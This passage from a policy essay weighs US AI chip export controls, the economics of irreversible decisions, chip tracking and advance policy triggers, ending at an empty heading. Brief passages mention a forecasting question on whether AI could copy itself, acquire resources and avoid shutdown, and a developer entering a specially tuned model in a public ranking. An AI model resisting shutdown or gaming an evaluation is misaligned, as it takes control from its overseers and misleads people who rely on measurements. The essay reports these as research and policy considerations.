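The limit's weakness was that it measured training compute rather than performance. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* reports that BIS considered compute a reasonable proxy for performance. Yet V3.2 took only about a twenty-fourth of 10^26 operations to train. If a model of that size had matched the best closed American models, the limit would not have moved, and American companies would have needed licences for models no better than a free Chinese one. A huge but mediocre open model would have raised the limit and freed better closed models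 from the licence requirement.

Any company that published a large enough model could have loosened the control for every other company. That makes sense if publication has made the capability common. But a company that wanted a weaker rule would have had a reason to publish, and a single release could have lifted the control on models with stronger hacking skills than the released one. A trigger based on tests of particular capabilities would avoid most of these errors, though officials would have to keep the tests secure and up to date.

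BIS never enforced the rule, so the floating limit remains untested.

### Futility and leakage

Sullivan and Feldman point out that chip controls become useless if China catches up with its own chips and software. The controls still buy time if China catches up by copying models, because a Chinese developer needs chips to run a copied model.

A control is futile when it would keep nothing from the rival even if officials enforced it perfectly. The right response is to drop it or move it to something that is still scarce. If the rival is getting around a control that could still work, the problem is leakage, which calls for better enforcement as long as the delay is worth the cost.

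The price Chinese companies pay for compute would be a good first indicator. Goodman and colleagues observed that the extra time, money and know-how needed to evade controls shrink quickly as computers become common. If a Chinese company pays twice as much as an American one for an hour on a comparable chip, the controls are probably still having an effect. If it pays 5% more, the controls probably have little effect, and officials need to find out where the chips come from. Subsidies or weak demand could also lower the price, so officials should look at quantities too.

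| Signal | What it suggests | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese factories produce enough chips for the largest training runs, using Chinese memory and dies | Futility of chip controls | End or greatly loosen them |
| Buyers in countries with free access to Nvidia's chips choose Chinese ones without a subsidy | Futility of chip controls | Compete on price and quality |
| China's output rises, but the chips contain foreign dies or stockpiled foreign memory | Leakage | Close the route and watch whether output falls |
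| Compute costs Chinese companies little extra, and much of it is smuggled or rented | Leakage | Trace chips and check data-centre customers |
| Developers in several countries independently match a withheld capability and publish it | Futility of withholding that capability | Release it to defenders and prepare for attacks |
| Chinese models match American ones in skills that the public versions show, but not in those that safeguards block | Leakage through distillation | Limit mass querying and protect unreleased models |

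No single signal in the table would be enough to justify ending chip controls. For example, Beijing could arrange for a frontier model to be trained on Huawei chips by giving one company most of a year's output. It would be better evidence if several companies trained frontier models on Huawei chips in the same year and ordinary buyers still had enough chips.

Controls on chips and on chip-making tools can also fail at different times. If China could make enough 910C-class chips, controls on chips of that class would be futile, but tool controls might still stop it from making much better ones. Officials raised the 1990s limits on computers in this way, lifting controls on those that had become common and keeping them on more powerful ones.

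### Whether chips still matter when models are free

Supporters of denial can argue that even free models need chips to run. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each, and an H200 has 141 gigabytes, so one copy needs at least 20 H200s. The 750 or so chips that the November rule allows without a licence could hold about 37 copies. One copy can serve many people at once, but a country that wanted AI agents to do the work of millions of people would need far more.

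This argument is strong where the benefit grows with the number of copies, as it does for automated research and most economic uses. In those cases, a shortage of chips would slow China even if it had every American model, so controls should aim to limit the total compute it can use. That is harder than limiting the size of one cluster.

Denying compute works poorly where one copy of a model is enough. A group that can rent 20 chips, or use a smaller model like the ones DeepSeek distilled, can look for weaknesses in software. Chip controls would barely slow it, and the roughly $1,000 attacks on Firefox suggest that the expense would not stop it either.

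The argument also weakens over time as each task needs fewer chips. If the number needed fell by 80% a year, a stock that could support a million workers this year could support 25 million two years later. China would still be short of chips for the newest models, which often need more computation for each answer, but it could use older ones widely. On the general-purpose view, wide use of a slightly older model may matter more than limited use of the best one.

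Free models make chips the scarcer part of what Washington can offer partners. A ministry in Nairobi can download a Chinese model today, but it still needs somewhere to run it. As long as China has few chips to spare, American hardware and cloud services can compete even with a free model. If Huawei began exporting large numbers of chips, Washington would lose that advantage at about the same time as its controls on chips for China became futile.

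## Which choice is harder to undo

If Washington loosens its chip controls too early, it may be unable to take back chips already sold, but if it keeps them too long, customers may switch permanently to other suppliers. Amodei's argument that chip controls "preserve optionality" addresses the first risk. Economic research on irreversible decisions offers a way to weigh that risk against the second.

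### The value of waiting

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to build on wild land, which permanently destroys its natural value, or preserve it and keep the choice open. They showed that planners who will later learn more about the land's value should sometimes preserve it even if building now has a positive expected profit. Claude Henry similarly found, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often. Both results hold even if planners are not averse to risk, because waiting lets them act on what they learn.

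Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck extended the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one item a year. The item sells for $200 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $300 or $100, with equal chances. At 10% interest, building now is worth $600 on average, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773.

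The same reasoning applies to chip exports. In an invented example, exporting now gains 10 if the general-purpose view is right, which has a probability of 0.8, and loses 30 if the superweapon view is right. The expected gain is 8 − 6 = 2, so exporting looks worthwhile. But suppose officials will know in a year which view is right. If they wait and export only if the general-purpose view is right, they gain 7 instead of 10, because they lose a year of sales, but they avoid the possible loss of 30. The expected gain from waiting is 0.8 × 7 = 5.6.

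This assumes the buyer will still be there. If waiting drives the buyer permanently to another supplier with probability s, the expected gain from waiting falls to 5.6 × (1 − s). Waiting is then the better choice only if s is below about 64%.

That limit depends a lot on the chance of a superweapon. If that chance is 10% instead of 20%, exporting now is worth 6 and waiting is worth 6.3, so exporting now is better if the chance of losing the buyer is above about 5%. If the chance of a superweapon is 25% or more, exporting now has no expected gain, and waiting is better however likely the buyer is to leave.

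### How quickly each form of access can be withdrawn

Exporting now is less risky if the supplier can withdraw access later. In the example, exporting now is better than waiting if cutting the buyer off in time would reduce the loss in the superweapon case from 30 to below 12.

| Form of access | How the supplier can withdraw it | How long that takes | What the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published model weights | It cannot | Never | The model |
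| Chips sold outright | Refuse replacements and wait for the chips to age | Years | The chips and any models trained on them |
| Rented compute | End the rental | Days, unless the law or contract allows longer | Any models trained on it |
| Hosted models | Close the accounts | Days or less | The answers already received |

Commey's analysis includes a one-time penalty for publishing an AI model, because publication is permanent and the other terms do not account for that. The baseline sets this penalty at zero if the developer keeps control of the model. Commey accepts that keeping control can also cause lasting losses, for example if someone breaks into the provider's systems or a single failure cuts off many users at once.

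The effect of publishing a model fades, even though the file remains. Woodward and Rogoyski, computer security and AI researchers at the University of Surrey, cite an estimate that better algorithms alone halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival could train an equally capable model two years later with an eighth of the compute. Publication would have helped the rival little by then, unless the rival had already used the model to speed up its research or break into networks.

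Chips lose importance in a similar way. Suppose a shipment doubles a country's compute, and its other supplies then double every year. The shipment makes up half of the country's compute at first, a third after one year, a fifth after two and a ninth after three. This decline can be too slow to be useful. Several years after the H100 came out, about 750 of them are still enough to require a licence under the November 2026 rule.

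The law can restrict a chip's use after delivery, as the November rule does when a data centre begins renting to Chinese companies above the limit. Exporters must warn buyers about this, according to National Law Review. But the restriction depends on the data centre's owner complying, and BIS's main leverage over an owner outside the United States is the owner's need for more American chips.

The November rule's 90-day grace period shows that withdrawing rented compute can also take longer than technically necessary. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers remote access used to train or supply models for Chinese companies. This coverage could prevent a customer from taking away a newly trained model, but it cannot retrieve one the customer has already copied.

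### What on-chip controls would change

Location checks would help officials discover that a buyer had moved chips. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Bloomberg found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre reportedly linked to Alice Huang, and that their maker, Gigabyte, confirmed it had originally shipped them to a Malaysian customer. A working location check could have alerted officials when the servers came online in Shanghai. It would not have stopped the servers from running, but officials could have refused the Malaysian customer any more chips.

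On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require non-American "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out AI hardware, to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The software covered just over 100,000 chips, about a sixth of the number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong that month. According to the Taiwanese report *防走私！輝達加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, published by UDN, it is a small program that customers install on their own servers, with no built-in GPS or remote off switch. Smugglers would presumably not install it, so it mainly helps show that honest customers still have their chips.

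According to Eastland, the Chip Security Act, one of the bills headed for the annual defence bill, would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gave the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and let periodic on-site audits satisfy it. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that owners could move smuggled chips before a scheduled audit, and says nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for this reason.

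The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the proposed tracking mechanisms "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could build them, though they never put this in writing (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia's November announcement makes Foster's account more believable, at least for software that customers agree to run.

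Foster also plans a stricter bill in 2027, under which an advanced chip would need a verified licence before it could connect. Exports of new chips would then be easier to undo, much closer to rented compute, because Washington could let a licence lapse. The bill would not affect chips already abroad. Export Compliance Daily (2025) quoted Nvidia as saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too.

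A remote switch would also worry honest buyers. Chinese regulators objected to the H20 over alleged security risks even though Nvidia denied building in any such control. A Brazilian ministry might accept a location check more readily than a switch controlled from Washington. In the example, if a switch cut the loss in the superweapon case from 30 to 3, selling chips with it would be worth 7.4. That is better than waiting, unless the switch drove away more than about a quarter of the buyers.

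### What withholding changes for good

Congress classified commercial communications satellites as munitions in 1998, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as "ITAR-free", meaning not subject to American arms-export rules. A former congressman who voted for the change recounts this in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), which opposes the new chip bills, and warns that customers who have invested in a competing system are much harder to win back.

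He applied the same argument to Huawei, which he said had shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The 2025 figure alone exceeds what Kessler thought Huawei could make in that whole year, so the count may include stockpiled or less powerful chips. Huawei would also have grown without the controls, since Beijing wanted its own chip industry before they began. But Chinese chip factories would not close if Washington eased the controls. When Washington allowed H200 sales in 2026, Beijing kept most of the chips out, and the market did not return to its earlier state.

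Woodward and Rogoyski give an example in which allies also built an alternative. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe then paid for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Russia restored its GLONASS network and China developed BeiDou, and the three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars. GPS still kept its users, since many phones now combine signals from several systems. The alternatives mainly reduced Washington's power to cut others off.

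The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave partners a similar reason to prepare. Companies that used the models through large cloud platforms lost access when Anthropic's direct customers did, because the government order applied to the developer, and some businesses had to stop mid-task. Their continuity plans covered supplier failures, but not an order that the supplier could not lift. French president Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

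Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments should respond with limited "sovereign AI", meaning national control over some of the AI a country uses. They advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from both the United States and China, and to store the weights of an open-weight model domestically as a fallback. Published weights cannot be withdrawn, which is a risk for the publisher but makes the model dependable for the user. Future Chinese releases are less certain because Beijing could restrict them, and in July 2026 Washington was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models.

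Woodward and Rogoyski think that countries starting with little AI capability cannot realistically train frontier models, but that enough domestic computing to run existing models for sensitive work would cost them tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Even running an existing model as a fallback takes hardware. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite a CNAS index in which about 70% of sovereign AI projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. In *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Ahmed and Chorev (2026) similarly expect rapid progress in AI to frustrate countries that want to escape dependence.

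There is little evidence that the June withdrawal changed what partners buy. Britain had launched a £500 million investment programme for domestic AI companies in April, before the withdrawal, and many other countries already had sovereign AI budgets. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that they are generalising from a single case, but they argue that June was not an aberration because governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works.

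Partner countries faced another interruption in November, when Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, responded by asking Nvidia to disclose its corporate customers to help prevent illegal re-exports. His request does not suggest Malaysia was about to abandon American suppliers.

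For most partners, the chance of permanently losing a buyer during a one-year delay is therefore probably well below 64%. Users can switch models quickly, as they did after R1, but they can also switch back. A ministry that moves its records to a Chinese cloud may stay there for years, but the move is slow and China has few chips to spare. The chance would rise if Huawei began exporting in quantity, or if Washington interrupted supply so often that partners stopped believing the interruptions were temporary.

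### Whether the information will arrive in time

The example so far assumes that officials know the truth after a year. A more realistic year might bring a warning if the superweapon view is right, and otherwise only silence. Suppose that officials export after a year without a warning. If a warning would have appeared with probability d, the expected gain from waiting is:

0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × (1 − d) × 30 = 6d − 0.4

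Waiting beats exporting now only if d is above 40%, even if no buyer leaves. If d is 30%, waiting is worth 1.4, less than the 2 from exporting now. Waiting a second year would not help. If the gain from exporting had fallen to 4 by then, the expected value of waiting would be about 0.3.

Access that the supplier can withdraw does better here, because the supplier can still act on the warning after sales begin. If d is 30% and cutting the buyer off after a warning means a loss of 3, renting now is worth about 3.6.

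The size of d depends on the danger. Outsiders with access to companies can measure whether AI is speeding up AI research, as METR did at Anthropic in 2026. Regular checks might therefore detect a dangerous acceleration within a year, but they would require the same access at the companies that mattered, including Chinese ones. A secret advance in finding submarines might come without warning.

Evidence for the general-purpose view comes even more slowly. Ding expects AI to take decades to raise productivity across an economy, so no single year could show that he is right. If d is 30%, a year without a warning lowers the estimated probability of the superweapon view from 20% to only about 15%. An official who insisted on proof that exports were safe could still be waiting when partners made other arrangements.

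A warning also has to arrive while the government still has time to act on it. In June, the government stopped access to two models within days, but BIS took eighteen months to replace the Diffusion Rule. If BIS took that long to respond to evidence of a dangerous breakthrough, a buyer could keep receiving chips for another eighteen months, and the government would have no way to get them back.

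## Committing in advance to signposts

BIS took eighteen months to replace the Diffusion Rule. A government could respond to a warning sooner if it had already decided what evidence would change its policy, and how. Sullivan and Feldman want intelligence agencies to track such evidence, but they don't specify the thresholds or the responses. Military and flood planners have methods for choosing both.

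### Planning around assumptions

RAND developed one such method for the US Army as the Cold War ended and extrapolating from a single likely future stopped making sense. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe five steps:

1. Planners list the important assumptions behind an existing plan. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly without it.
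2. They look for events that could plausibly break each assumption within the period the plan covers.
3. For each vulnerable assumption they choose a signpost, an event or threshold that clearly shows the assumption becoming more or less vulnerable.
4. They choose shaping actions, which try to keep the assumption from failing, or to make it fail if that would be welcome.
5. They choose hedging actions, which prepare for the failure. To find them, planners imagine a plausible world in which the assumption has already failed and replan from there.

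Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, concentrates on assumptions that are both vulnerable and "load-bearing". American chip controls depend on one such assumption, that China cannot soon replace the chips Washington withholds. New Chinese memory factories could make that assumption false, so the number of AI chips Huawei builds with Chinese memory would be a useful signpost. Controls on chip-making tools are a shaping action, while helping American companies prepare to compete with Huawei in Brazil or Malaysia would be a hedging action.

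Warren Walker and colleagues made signposts more binding in a method they called adaptive policymaking (2001). Planners give each signpost a trigger. When a signpost reaches its trigger, they make a small correction to keep the plan on course or, if the plan's basic assumptions have failed, reassess the whole plan.

In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, who worked on Dutch water management, combined this with maps of alternative routes. In their method, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, planners estimate the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its objectives. They also work out which other measures could take over and which early choices would rule them out. Since a new measure takes time to put in place, the trigger has to come well before the old one fails.

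### How London set its flood triggers

The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, has protected London from North Sea storm surges since the 1980s, but rising seas will eventually make it inadequate. According to the Environment Agency's monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the estuary's defences protect 1.42 million people. In its long-term plan, published in 2012, the agency's central estimate was that extreme water levels would rise 0.9 metres by 2100, but it could not rule out 2.7 metres.

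Every option in the plan starts by maintaining and raising the existing defences, and the options diverge only later, so the planners avoided relying on either figure. *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives the thresholds for each major step. The deadlines come from the agency's reviews.

| Step | Threshold | Original deadline | Deadline since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | Extreme water level at Southend above 5.24 m | 2040 | 2040 |
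| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | Barrier closes 50 times a year on average | 2065 | 2050 |
| Upgrade or replace the barrier | Extreme water level at the barrier above 6.5 m | Choose by 2050, finish by 2070 | Choose by 2040, finish by 2070 |

(The extreme water level is one with a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year. The heights are above Britain's standard reference level.)

Each threshold depends on what the defences can withstand. If the barrier closed more than about 50 times a year, engineers would have too little time to maintain it and ships would often have to wait. With higher walls upstream, more high tides can pass safely, so the barrier can close less often.

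Flood planners on the Thames turn a threshold into a trigger by estimating when the water will reach it and subtracting the time the next step takes. They expect the present barrier to protect London adequately until about 2070. They first allowed twenty years to plan and build its successor, but the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains that they now allow thirty, to leave enough time for planning and approval. The decision is therefore due ten years earlier, although the 2070 deadline is unchanged.

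Newer projections can also change the dates. The sea at Southend rose by about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year from 1990. The required heights stay fixed, according to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. It also says the agency will need rights to land for every option until it chooses one. To keep those options open, the agency has to pay for land it may never use.

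The plan's threshold is a long-run average, so the plan coped with a misleading reading from one very wet winter. Carbon Brief's *Thames Barrier's extraordinary year prompts government to reconsider long term flood plans* (2014) reported that the barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, reaching the threshold number for the first time, and that London's mayor, Boris Johnson, called for a review of the city's flood plans.

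It has been less successful at securing money. PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* reports that the estimated cost has risen by about 50% since 2012 and that it is unclear who will pay. A government can have a trigger for when to act and still lack the means to do so.

Officials could set a trigger for chip controls in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the controls stop being worthwhile once China makes the equivalent of 2 million H100s a year from its own parts, and that its output doubles every year. If BIS again needed eighteen months to replace a rule, it should start when output reaches about 700,000, because output would reach 2 million eighteen months later. An agency that needed only six months could wait until output was about 1.4 million.

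The comparison with London is limited because the sea rises slowly, tide gauges measure it openly, and it does not react to the plan. Beijing could read a published trigger and try to reach or avoid it.

### If-then commitments by AI developers

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, proposed a similar approach for AI in a 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. A developer promises to have specified safeguards in place if a model gains a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they are not ready. One of his examples is a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. People who disagree about how soon such a model will exist can still agree on what to do when it does, which also makes the idea attractive for the dispute over chips.

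Some developers already had such policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 tied stronger safeguards to levels of capability, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind set thresholds of their own. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds.

These thresholds have sometimes changed what companies do. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with tighter security and stronger safeguards against helping people make weapons, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold.

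In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a reasonable case for the change, since a developer that pauses alone may let less careful ones overtake it. But that was just as true in 2023, and a commitment that ignored this risk was likely to be dropped under competition. Anthropic had also written the trigger, measured it and kept the power to delete it, so nobody outside the company could hold it to the pledge.

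Governments have a similar record. The US government left its 1996 limits on computer exports unchanged for more than three years, although Goodman and colleagues had advised recalculating them at least once a year.

### National triggers for AI

RAND has proposed something closer to a national system of signposts. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend "clear reassessment triggers". They say officials should revise any plan that assumes advanced AI is far off if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Language models drafted the report, and RAND researchers directed and checked it.

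They also vary the trigger for action by type of policy. Security measures should follow demonstrated capabilities, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can wait until AI affects jobs, although governments must build the programmes earlier. Support for research and infrastructure should continue regardless of forecasts. By this logic, withholding model weights should depend on tests of the model, while subsidies for partners' data centres could depend on how widely partners use them.

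But Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that trigger a response automatically. They think thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that experts will dispute how to interpret a reading, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

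Their own example shows the difficulty. On Anthropic's index for August 2026, AI had passed the halfway mark for research work done under close direction, but not for work that it led. Whether AI had "substantially automated" half of the research depends on which of these levels counts, so officials could claim or deny that the trigger had been reached, depending on whether they wanted to act. A usable trigger would have to name the level, the companies and the person who decides.

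### What a commitment gains

Committing in advance makes lobbying harder. Nvidia could argue for H200 sales on almost any grounds in 2025 because BIS had not said what would justify a higher limit. If BIS had tied the limit to China's chip output, Nvidia would have had to show that output had risen. Companies would still lobby over the choice of trigger, but they would know less then about whom it would favour.

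Writing down in advance which indicator readings would count against a policy also makes those readings harder to explain away later. Without that commitment, supporters of denial can use a gap of any size between American and Chinese models to argue for controls, and supporters of diffusion can treat every Chinese advance as proof that denial is futile.

Partners and rivals could plan better too. A Brazilian cloud company could use published readings of the signposts to judge whether its supply was at risk, which nobody could have done before the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. Beijing might find tighter controls less alarming if Washington had tied them to a specific danger and said what would end them, and if Beijing believed it.

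### Why triggers fail

A rival or a company can game a trigger. If Washington promised to ease controls once half the chips in China's new data centres were Chinese, Beijing could reach that share without making more chips, by keeping H200s out. Developers have gamed public measures when less was at stake. Sarma and colleagues describe how the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned for conversation and differed substantially from the one it released.

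Dewar and colleagues considered it a basic challenge to choose signposts that are unambiguous and that nobody can fake. Beijing wants the controls lifted, so it has reason to exaggerate how well it can manage without American chips. Nvidia also wants them lifted, so it benefits from high estimates of Huawei's output. Quantities that are hard to fake, such as finished chips that independent engineers can take apart, make better measures than shares or rankings. Officials could also keep the exact thresholds secret, but then partners could not check the reason for a change in strategy.

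The data may be missing, secret or late. With a trigger of 700,000 H100 equivalents a year, Kessler's estimate of Huawei's 2025 output would suggest waiting for years and SemiAnalysis's would suggest preparing immediately, so the commitment must specify whose estimate counts. Evidence about submarines will stay classified. Monitoring can run late even when nothing is secret. The Environment Agency planned to publish its updated Thames plan in 2022 but published it in April 2023. It planned the next review for 2025 but did not add a summary of it to its web page on the plan, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023), until August 2026. A year's delay matters little for a barrier due in 2070, but it could be longer than the entire American lead in AI.

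The hardest problem is that the government may not act when a threshold is crossed. A president can drop a predecessor's trigger, as Trump's officials dropped the Diffusion Rule with its floating limit on model weights. Congress can bind a president, but it can also bind officials to outdated controls, as it did with the 1997 computer law.

One remedy is to set defaults that take effect if nobody makes a decision. A control could lapse on a fixed date unless officials renewed it and published their reasons. A dangerous reading on an indicator could trigger a 90-day suspension of new licences for the largest clusters while officials reviewed the evidence. Any automatic step should be small and easy to reverse, because a false alarm that cut off partners for months would do lasting harm.

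Requiring two indicators to agree also reduces false alarms, but it misses more real dangers. Suppose that each indicator has a 10% chance of a false alarm in a year and a 70% chance of detecting a real danger, and that their errors are independent. If either can trigger action, the chance of a false alarm is 19% and the chance of detection is 91%. If both must agree, those chances fall to 1% and 49%. A sensible compromise is to start a review when one indicator gives a warning, but to change policy only when a combination does.

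### A specimen set of signposts

The values and dates in this table are illustrative. They draw on the measurements available in late 2026, but no government has adopted them, and someone with different views about the danger would choose others.

| Indicator | Measure | Who measures it | Favours denial | Favours diffusion | Action | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | Months by which the best Chinese model trails the best American one on private tests | CAISI; UK AISI repeats the tests | 6 or more | 3 or fewer, twice running | Withhold the strongest models' weights, or license them widely | 30 June 2027 |
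| Research feedback | Speed of progress at the largest American developers, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Outside evaluators such as METR, reporting to CAISI in confidence | Whole confidence interval above 1.5 times, in two readings six months apart | Best estimate below 1.2 times, in two readings | Lower or raise the amount of compute Chinese companies may rent without a licence | 31 May 2027 |
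| Military effect | Estimated chance that Chinese AI will help expose American missile submarines within five years | Intelligence agencies and the navy, in secret | Above 10% | Below 2% | Protect the submarines, then restrict chips and sensing data; or ease those restrictions | 30 September 2027 |
| Commoditization | AI chips China makes in a year with its own dies and memory, in H100 equivalents | BIS and intelligence agencies; outside engineers take sample chips apart | Below 350,000 | Above 700,000 | Tighten or ease limits on chips of the class China can make | 31 March 2027 |

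A single reading in either column would oblige officials to hold a review within 60 days and publish as much of the result as secrecy allowed. Policy would change only on these combinations:

- Washington tightens chip controls on China if research feedback or military effect favours denial and commoditization does too. Without the second condition, China could soon replace whatever it lost.
- It eases them if commoditization favours diffusion and neither research feedback nor military effect favours denial.
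- It licenses the strongest American models widely if the lead favours diffusion and research feedback does not favour denial.

Protecting submarines would not need a second indicator, because it does not deny anyone anything. Partners would keep their access unless their chips were reaching China. Readings between the values in the two columns would not change policy, so small errors would not push it back and forth.

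On the evidence available in early December 2026, these rules would leave the chip controls unchanged. CAISI estimates the lead at about eight months, which favours denial. Chinese output from purely Chinese parts was probably below 350,000, given how much foreign memory and how many foreign dies Huawei has used. But METR's confidence interval for the speed-up at Anthropic, 1.5 to 2.8, is not entirely above the required 1.5, and it comes from one reading at one company. No public reading exists for submarines. If the confidence intervals at several developers were entirely above 1.5 in both spring and autumn 2027, the first combination would be complete, and Washington would reduce how much compute Chinese companies could rent.

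## Why analysts and governments disagree on thresholds

The example rules would have left American chip controls unchanged in December 2026. Officials could reject that result because they expect China to replace American chips sooner, define "lead" differently, care more about losing foreign customers than about strengthening a rival, or work for an agency that would gain from a different answer. Better measurements can settle the dispute over how soon China will replace American chips, but they do much less to resolve the other disagreements.

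### An experiment with sceptics

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree jointly design tests that could decide between their views (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, ran one on AI in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

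The 22 participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. Of the eleven "sceptics", nine were superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and two were specialists. The eleven "concerned" participants were all specialists, whom FRI found through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism movement. For eight weeks, both groups read, made forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

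The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median concerned participant's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because of the new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably does not explain the gap.

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues paired each sceptic with each concerned participant and calculated that, for the median pair, learning the answer would on average shrink the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

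The two groups also wanted different evidence. Sceptics would respond most to new lethal technologies or demonstrations of AI seeking power, and the concerned group to progress in making AI behave as intended. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a fairly informative question for each group. Depending on the answer, a concerned participant's estimate would move from 25% to either 6.2% or 29.7%, and a sceptic's from 1% to either 3.4% or 0.4%. If a policy is worthwhile only above 10%, the concerned participant might drop it after good news, but the sceptic would oppose it whatever the answer. If the threshold is 3%, only the sceptic could change sides.

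The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping events by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Compute denial gains a few years at most, so it appeals much more to someone who expects the danger in 2045.

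This study was small and was about extinction. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could still believe that a year's lead in AI would decide a war, so the study is better evidence of how people respond to argument than of how many would support chip controls.

### What later panels agree on

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now also runs a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists predicted how long a software task the best AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert takes. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR measured Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

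Views about the long run changed less. FRI asked panelists to rate AI's likely importance in 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity scores 8 and the rise of humans 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered about nine months earlier, 74% stayed within a point of their first forecast. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated forecasts of AI's abilities from forecasts of its effects. They surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public, using scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. On average, economists put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61%. Experts' forecasts for the economy in 2050 differed mainly because they disagreed about the effects of very capable AI, and much less because they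 disagreed about when it would arrive.

In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to predict what would follow from hypothetical evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. METR reported significant disagreement about what such measurements imply. Two officials could therefore accept METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed and still disagree about what a year's lead is worth.

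### Two camps and the next few years

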